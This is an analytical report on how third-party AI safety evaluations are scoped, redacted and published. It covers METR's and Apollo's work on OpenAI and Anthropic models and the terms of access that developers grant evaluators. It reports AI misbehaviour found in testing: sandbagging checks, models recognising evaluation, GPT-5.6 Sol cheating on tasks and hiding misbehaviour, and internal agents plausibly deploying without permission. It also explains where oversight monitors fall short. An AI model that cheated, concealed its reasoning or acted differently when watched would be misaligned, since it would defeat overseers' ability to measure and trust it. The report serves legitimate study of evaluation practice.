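Suppose a coder applies the Audit Cards template to Larkfield's system card for Wren, finds nothing about how long Calder had the model, and scores resource access as 0. Larkfield knows the dates, and Calder may have put them in its report, so the score shows only that the public wasn't told. Similarly, a system card that omits a fault doesn't prove that the evaluator missed the fault or kept it from the developer. A coder who reads only the published text also can't tell whether the evaluator never wrote a fact down or the developer cut it before publication.

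The coder may also have missed published information. After the transparency index team sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. For the six companies that had not supplied their own information, the team also used an AI agent to search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the team had found for 8. High agreement between coders does not rule out this kind of error, because two coders who both miss a page will agree that the information is missing.

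The agent index handles missing information better than most surveys. It uses "none found" where no public information could be found and "none" only where something was confirmed not to exist. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments, which left many of the "none found" entries unexplained.

Statements in a report can be wrong. If Larkfield had written that Calder's test machines had no internet connection, the statement would have been false, but a coder would still have given the report credit for describing the test environment. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge in *Audit Cards* that evaluators' disclosures remain difficult to verify even when they are fuller. A report with a perfect score might therefore contain only attested claims.

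### Why developers leave things out

Reed and colleagues suggest three reasons why developers might withhold details of chemical and biological tests, though these are guesses and not statements from the companies. The details might help someone misuse biology, they might be commercially valuable, and test questions that become public can end up in the training data of later models, which would then learn the answers.

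Each reason covers only some of the omissions. The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold some questions, and perhaps the methods that elicited the model's most capable answers. Commercial secrecy also applies to those methods, since a company could use them to improve its products. The risk of spoiling the test comes mainly from publishing the questions and answers, and is much smaller for one sample question than for the whole set. A developer can publish a sample with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 biological risk study. If it can't safely publish its elicitation methods, it can show them to an outside body that then states publicly whether they followed good practice. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements when a developer had withheld details because they were sensitive.

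None of the three reasons explains why a system card should omit the number of questions, the margin of error or the scores of human experts, which are often already in the benchmark's original paper. Nor do they explain why it should omit how many days an evaluator had or who paid for the work. A developer might have a different reason for not committing to a result that would change its conclusion. The science is unsettled, and the developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept this, but still want developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, which they could revise later.

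In interviews, developers and evaluators have explained why reports leave information out. One evaluator told the Audit Cards team that reports lack detail about the evaluators because time is short, or because the writers think the technical content is enough to show the quality of the work. For their study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. Some said they lacked staff or good methods. One said that companies run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that firms had stopped reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. Such reporting was common until the third quarter of 2023 and then fell sharply, so the companies that stopped had been able to publish the figures.

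## Evaluation reports that are inconclusive or rest on the developer's word

Four evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show how evaluators reached conclusions with facts missing, which a survey can't show by counting the missing facts. They show this because the evaluators recorded what they had not finished or could not test. METR did three of the evaluations, on OpenAI's models and methods, and Apollo Research did the fourth, on an Anthropic model.

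### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's system card lists four tentative conclusions from METR. The model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It was unlikely to be able to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development. It was also unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring computing resources and running on them without human control. METR thought these three conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to gpt-5-thinking.

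METR based these conclusions partly on its own measurements. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. The figure for o3 was 1.5 hours, and the increase was in line with the long-term trend. METR also had an AI monitor read the model's reasoning in 789 runs for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The monitor found no clear evidence of it. However, people who read some of the reasoning found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

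Such measurements can mislead if a developer has trained a model, perhaps by accident, to hide its abilities or its reasoning. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in its measurements. The system card summarises six of the answers.

| OpenAI's assurance | METR's own evidence | If the assurance is false |
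|---|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities | None direct | The estimate of 2 hours 15 minutes is too low |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The model sometimes reasoned openly about being tested | The clean result on 789 runs means little |
| The measured abilities fit the growth in computing power used for training | The estimate fits METR's own trend over time | Low scores may be a sign of sandbagging, and high ones leave less margin for the next model |
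| OpenAI has no particular reason to think the reasoning is harder to monitor than METR assumes | METR read the reasoning in some tests | The clean result on 789 runs is weaker |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's main results | None | Any of the four conclusions could fail |
| OpenAI knows of no technique or internal tool that drastically improves performance | None | The model can do more than METR measured |

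All six are attested claims. The one about computing power comes closest to being checked, but METR could compare the score only with earlier scores, and only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had used. The last two concern what OpenAI's staff knew, so an outsider could check them only by interviewing the staff or searching the company's records, not by testing the model.

METR's conclusions don't depend equally on the six. It judged the model to be far short of the abilities needed for research automation or rogue replication, and those two conclusions would probably have held even if OpenAI had withheld a tool that doubled the task length to 4.5 hours. The conclusion about misleading researchers is more fragile because it depends on the model's reasoning being visible. If the runs were independent and the monitor noticed every case, 789 clean runs would put an upper bound of about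 0.4% on the share of runs with sandbagging. If training had taught the model to conceal such reasoning, so that the monitor noticed only one case in ten, the bound would rise to about 4%. The card doesn't state the share of cases the monitor could catch.

Readers also can't see exactly what OpenAI promised. Sato, a METR staff member, said in an online comment that METR had removed details and specific wording of the checklist from its public report, and that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions.

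In November 2025 METR published a similar list for a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a change in wording that could matter. In the August summary, OpenAI stated that it knew of no technique that drastically improved performance. In the November summary, OpenAI had *shared with METR* any such technique it knew of, so some may have existed. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI's answer had changed or METR had summarised it differently. The November list also refers to GPT-5's reasoning where it should presumably refer to the new model's, probably because the text was carried over from August.

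METR is more explicit in the November report, where it states that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true. The report also shows how much an evaluator relies on the developer for basic facts. On November 11 OpenAI told METR that the version it had was final. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected it and said that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

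By then METR had tested its sandbagging monitor on a set of artificial examples of sandbagging, and it caught 79% of them. The monitor flagged 7 of 51 runs of the new model, and people who read those seven judged them all to be false alarms. If real sandbagging is as easy to notice as the artificial kind, and the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with sandbagging is about 7%. This bound is loose, and METR called its evidence on this point weak, but a reader can at least calculate it.

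### Three task lengths for GPT-5.6 Sol

How METR scored cheating made little difference to its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It confirmed 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs, and counting them as successes would have raised the estimated task length from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. The scoring rule mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated a third estimate by discarding the cheating runs, in addition to the estimates of about 11 and more than 270 hours mentioned earlier.

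| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

To make such an estimate, METR gives a model many tasks that take humans a known amount of time, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The curve normally falls as tasks get longer, and the estimate is the task length at which it crosses 50%. If the model appears to succeed at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond them, where METR has no data. A few runs in which the model cheats on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

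Each way of scoring runs with cheating has a flaw. Counting them as failures makes the 11.3-hour estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly but cheated because it was easier. Undetected cheating would make the same estimate too high. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

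METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so an evaluator that followed it and published one number would have reported 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Readers would have concluded that OpenAI's new model was unremarkable, while readers given only the 270-hour figure would have concluded that it was far ahead of every competitor. Adding the 11.3-hour estimate's confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours would not have helped much. The interval excludes both of the other estimates because it reflects uncertainty about the tasks but not about the scoring rule. METR published all three estimates and stated that it considered none of them a robust measurement.

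METR nevertheless said it did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model's abilities in software and research were far beyond the best available. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR's own test had failed to give a usable number, its conclusion depended more on figures from the company it was evaluating.

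METR's conclusion also does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about Sol. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has a threshold called High and a more serious one called Critical. METR wrote that it did not believe Sol reached Critical for AI self-improvement, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that Sol does not reach even High. The card opens with the six things OpenAI considers most important to know, mostly about cybersecurity and safeguards, and METR's failure to obtain a robust measurement is not among them.

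METR found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model's cheating and its attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR reasoned that the same practices would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. However, catching overt misbehaviour is weak evidence that they would catch a model that was better at hiding it. METR acknowledged that it may worry more if later models show less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It added that tests before release cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

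### Why Apollo Research did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

METR offered a conclusion despite its failed measurement, but Apollo Research declined to give one for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model often recognised that it was being tested and partly for lack of time.

Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, then released the model on February 5. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model's outputs frequently included remarks that it was being evaluated. A model that detects evaluation might behave well only during evaluation. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it provided no formal assessment.

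Anthropic reported this in a separate section of the system card, where it first acknowledged that the work was inconclusive and then printed a summary that Apollo helped to write and endorsed. The summary ends with a warning that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo meant that d, the chance of detecting a problem in the earlier formula, might be so low that a clean result meant almost nothing. Without that warning, many people would have taken "no egregious misalignment" to mean that the model had passed.

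The summary omits how many tests Apollo ran and how often the model recognised them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page that lists its work on developers' models, gives even less detail. It states that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment, but gives no reason. This is the only refusal among the page's 16 entries. The other entries show that a model's ability to recognise tests does not by itself prevent an assessment. Apollo reported strong awareness of testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with evidence of sandbagging. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had observed.

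UK AISI faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.6 but chose to publish its findings. It tested an early version for three working days, looking for attempts to sabotage AI safety research, and found none. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. UK AISI warned that the model might behave differently given a real opportunity for sabotage, or might sabotage research too rarely for the tests to catch.

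The 2.3% figure and Apollo's report of frequent remarks about testing can both be correct despite their apparent conflict, since the two groups used different scenarios and may have used different versions of the model. Apollo didn't publish its rate, so readers can't compare the two results. Apollo had good reason to refuse an overall verdict, but publishing the rate alongside the refusal would have given readers more information without implying that the model was safe.

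Later summaries of the evidence may also omit Apollo's warning. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report on the same model, repeats the report's claim that an assessment drawing partly on "external testing" found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The claim doesn't name the testers and would be literally true whether or not Anthropic counted Apollo's work. Someone who read only that sentence would not learn that one of the outside tests had been inconclusive.

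### Which gpt-oss recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR's fourth conclusion about GPT-5 and its verdict on Sol both concerned what a model could do. In the gpt-oss review, METR examined OpenAI's methods. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. A malicious user could try to make the model more dangerous this way, so OpenAI tried it first. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested whether it reached the High threshold.

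METR (2025) reviewed the plan for these experiments. It received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, and nobody asked it to consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

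METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. According to METR, OpenAI stated in the model card that it had adopted nine of the 17. METR's own figures add up to eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on extra tests, one of three requests for information, and not the single suggestion about safeguards. METR doesn't explain the difference, which may come from an urgent recommendation that it counted as only partly addressed.

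Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert score, so it seemed likely to matter in deciding whether a model was High. OpenAI followed METR's advice to check the test, fixed faults that had inflated scores, and ran all the models again. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test, in the form of laboratory procedures into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors.

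On two other urgent recommendations, OpenAI defined the kind of attacker it was considering and published graphs for a version of the model that it had trained only to stop refusing requests. METR had also asked for graphs showing how biology and hacking results improved as the model used more computation on each answer, but OpenAI provided them for only one test. METR still counted this as implemented, so its count of five implemented urgent recommendations is somewhat generous.

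The sixth urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it decided through "a holistic process" that weighed test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again after reading the published paper, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This is another attested claim. It matters because a threshold fixed in advance prevents a company from changing it after seeing a result, but neither METR nor the public can confirm that OpenAI's thresholds do this.

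METR describes each of the six urgent recommendations but not the other 11, of which OpenAI adopted three by METR's count. For those 11, it refers readers to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives the company's own account of what it adopted and why. The card appeared on August 5. By the time METR's account appeared eleven weeks later, anyone could have downloaded the model, and OpenAI could not recall the copies.

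Before publishing, METR removed a comparison of the final paper with the earlier draft that showed how OpenAI had responded on the High criteria. OpenAI had asked for the removal because it considered the draft confidential. METR disclosed the removal and said its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed on the point that most concerned METR, but not how they differed.

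### What became of the partial findings

In all four cases, the evaluator published what it had not finished or could not verify, or had the developer publish it. In its three evaluations, METR filled the gaps largely with material from OpenAI: assurances about training for GPT-5, benchmark scores for Sol, and a statement about unseen thresholds for gpt-oss. Apollo did not fill the gap in its evaluation, so it gave no verdict. Relying on OpenAI is often reasonable, since it knows more than anyone else about its own models, and METR disclosed what it was relying on. But someone who reads only that an independent evaluator found low risk may be getting, in part, the developer's own opinion.

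Better access can reduce this dependence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access behind its Frontier Risk Report let METR state a limit on the risk from internal AI agents without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Some of the evidence was still the companies' word, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR had sought the same kind of assurance for GPT-5.

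Four chosen cases can't establish how often partial findings reach the public. All four are well known because somebody disclosed the difficulty, and an evaluation whose awkward result was never disclosed could not have been chosen. They also reflect the practices of only two evaluators and two developers. METR's *Updates* lists ten evaluations, reviews and stress tests of companies' models or safety work between October 2025 and November 2026, including the Sol and gpt-oss reports. Even a study of all ten would miss any evaluation that METR began but never made public. To measure how often partial findings go unpublished, a researcher would need a list of every evaluation begun, and confidentiality agreements can prevent evaluators from supplying one.

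## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

The contract between an evaluator and a developer sets confidentiality terms, and it also settles who sees a draft, who can cut it, and whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts. Suppose that in the invented example Calder's staff had read the transcript in which Wren downloaded a hacking tool, and had written it up. Calder's contract with Larkfield would then determine whether the bank learned of the download.

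### How contract terms keep findings from readers

A confidentiality clause restricts publication most broadly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes contract language that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies ask most firms they work with to accept the same terms. The effect depends on how much counts as confidential. If the clause covers everything Calder learned during testing, Calder can't mention the download anywhere. Even the existence of an engagement can be secret, as with the unreleased models that METR refers to only by codename.

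A *veto right* lets the developer stop a report altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had this right over METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report, and could also have redacted any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. This is little evidence of how freely Anthropic would use a veto, because outsiders could not have read a review it had blocked.

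A *redaction right* lets the developer remove part of a report. Larkfield might cut only the name of the hacking tool, which the bank does not need, or it might cut the whole account of the download. If Calder may not mention the cut, the report looks complete. METR and Redwood Research accepted that condition when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI has since told Reuters that its standard practice lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, so either the summer review was an exception or the practice is new.

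Developers can also influence a report without using any formal right. After OpenAI had redacted non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They disclosed this and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that some of their decisions took into account the risk that a harsh report might deter other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. Such edits can keep a finding in the report but move it from the opening paragraph to a place where few people will read it.

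Terms on access and time take effect before publication, by making the evaluator less likely to find anything. OpenAI first offered the Hugging Face investigators two days, but they ended up with six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have had to base their conclusions on the incomplete set.

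Payment gives an evaluator a reason to please its client. METR takes no such payment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have given it free access and computing credit, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, but donors cannot supply unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, nobody who tests unreleased models could meet the operational condition, because they rely on the developer for access.

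A developer's choice of evaluator is the hardest influence to detect, because an evaluator that is never given access has no findings to suppress. The developer can pick an organisation whose methods are unlikely to find a particular problem, or decline to invite back one that embarrassed it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

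### The Frontier Risk Report as a record of process

The Frontier Risk Report, a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026, openly describes the concessions METR made. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. They had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions in response.

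METR also let any participating company withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until the company first approved some of its non-public information for the report. Since the private reports came before the approvals, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then left. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst private reports had withdrawn, the public report would still have named the same four participants. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out from the published report.

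A silent exit also gives bargaining power to the companies that stay. If an evaluator contests too many of a company's redactions, the company can leave unnoticed, and the evaluator may be unable to publish anything it learned there. METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and gave this as a reason both for offering the silent exit and for setting a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

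METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. At the start of the report, METR assures readers that, apart from what the report notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That can be true even if the companies made many other redactions.

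METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It gave this as an example of how its relationships with companies affected its work, although a careful editor might cut any claim for those reasons. It is unclear whether METR would have kept a flattering claim of the same quality. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which a bank choosing between two suppliers would want.

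The report was still not favourable to the companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, yet all four companies stayed in the pilot. METR stands by its conclusions, but it warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should learn.

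### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of two of those companies promised evaluators more freedom than the pilot had given them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. At the end of the month, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord commits the companies to independent evaluation but sets no rules for conducting it.

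Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on October 5. One person said Anthropic's position with some evaluators had shifted by October 8.

This account rests on anonymous sources, and both companies qualified it. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Neither company denied the account completely. The account may still be accurate for some of Anthropic's discussions, and OpenAI could control much of a report through redactions without approving the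 full text.

On October 14 METR published terms that it wanted developers to accept. As Reuters summarised them, they were private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help evaluators find problems that don't appear in transcripts and that an employee might not mention in front of a manager. Timely publication matters because a developer that can delay a report indefinitely can effectively block it. Openness about redactions and limits on access would let readers know when a report is incomplete. METR also wrote that month that outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

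### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new arrangements the next day. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. They are divided into three tiers, which determine how much they see and how freely they can publish.

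| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Narrowly scoped investigations | More information than the first tier | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Veto | Yes: evaluators need approval to publish | No | No |
| Redaction | Anthropic can withhold approval until the evaluator makes cuts | Yes, but evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | Only in narrowly defined categories, and evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
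| Members in October 2026 | SecureBio | None named | METR |

METR has six employees in the third tier, with Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits to them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, instead lists these as the categories that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. If METR can study the architecture, it can take it into account in its conclusions even without describing it, but if it never sees the architecture, it can't tell whether it has missed anything.

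SecureBio's place in the first tier resembles a trial period. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial lets a company find out whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval for its own report, which may determine whether it gets those extra rights. Anthropic's other partners, including Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, also have more limited rights than METR. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

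The old terms still applied to work already under way. METR's staff had agreed to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues before the announcement, so it was subject to Anthropic's veto when it appeared on October 20. They had seen only the internal risk report and expected different terms in future.

An evaluator's right to challenge redactions in public discourages a developer from making cuts it would struggle to defend. But it doesn't restore the missing information, because the evaluator must argue its case without revealing it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which METR disclosed redactions to its report on AI research at Anthropic.

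### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI has no published tiers, and each assessor works under its own terms.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, gave the most detailed account of its terms. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the participating staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.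 OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A separate rule bars Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version, so it would learn if that model were unusually deceptive, but the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, an escalation mechanism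 of the kind Charnock and colleagues recommended. Transluce will document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

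Under a more unusual term, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find logs that prove it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the findings that are hardest to document.

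In its first assessment, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

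Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, has the vaguest terms. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Leaks and independence

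Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. An evaluator who works at several developers could pass one company's methods to another, deliberately or by accident, and attackers also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers and evaluators have discussed having company staff observe embedded teams, and banning evaluators from working at another company while they are embedded at one. If that ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and each evaluator would depend more on a single developer.

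Control over publication is a poor defence against most of these risks, because a veto doesn't stop an evaluator from talking privately to a competitor. Security measures can at least partly prevent such leaks without suppressing any findings. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, the two outside researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments allow stronger security controls than other ways of giving outsiders deep access.

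Redactions are easier to justify, since a published report can give away a trade secret. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. A company may then remove the same paragraph for honest or self-serving reasons. Readers can't tell which, but the evaluator can, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator is free to object.

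Critics of OpenAI's programme think the company controls too much before assessors start writing. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that in many cases the company approves the members of assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees who have something awkward to report.

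Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The critics are still right that the agreements fall short of the promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz says the same of the programme as a whole, though he considers the four assessors credible and is glad the work is happening.

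It is harder to say whether an evaluator chosen by the developer can be independent. METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for access and still published that they had found flaws in its monitoring. An evaluator that depends on a developer can therefore publish unwelcome findings, but nobody can compare them with what an evaluator without such ties would have written. A right to publish also doesn't ensure that developers consider the findings when they make decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if developers give them little weight.

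Outsiders know about these terms because the participants were free to describe them or because someone spoke to a reporter. The publicly known terms are therefore probably more generous than average, and outsiders can't tell from participants' accounts how many engagements ended with nothing published. Apollo has promised two reports on its work at OpenAI and Transluce has promised one, so readers will at least notice if any of those doesn't appear.

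## Reviews that compared a company's private and public reports

Readers of a redacted report can't tell how much the missing passages matter, but METR sometimes can, because Anthropic has shown it private versions of several risk reports, often with internal data. METR's reviews are the most direct evidence of how far the public versions fall short of the private ones.

### The summer 2025 pilot

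Anthropic began with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant back doors in software for a future model to use, or tamper with its successors' training data. Anthropic examined nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

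METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR had access to much more than this argument. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. METR also saw the internal evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 had not passed Anthropic's threshold for autonomy, and it interviewed key employees.

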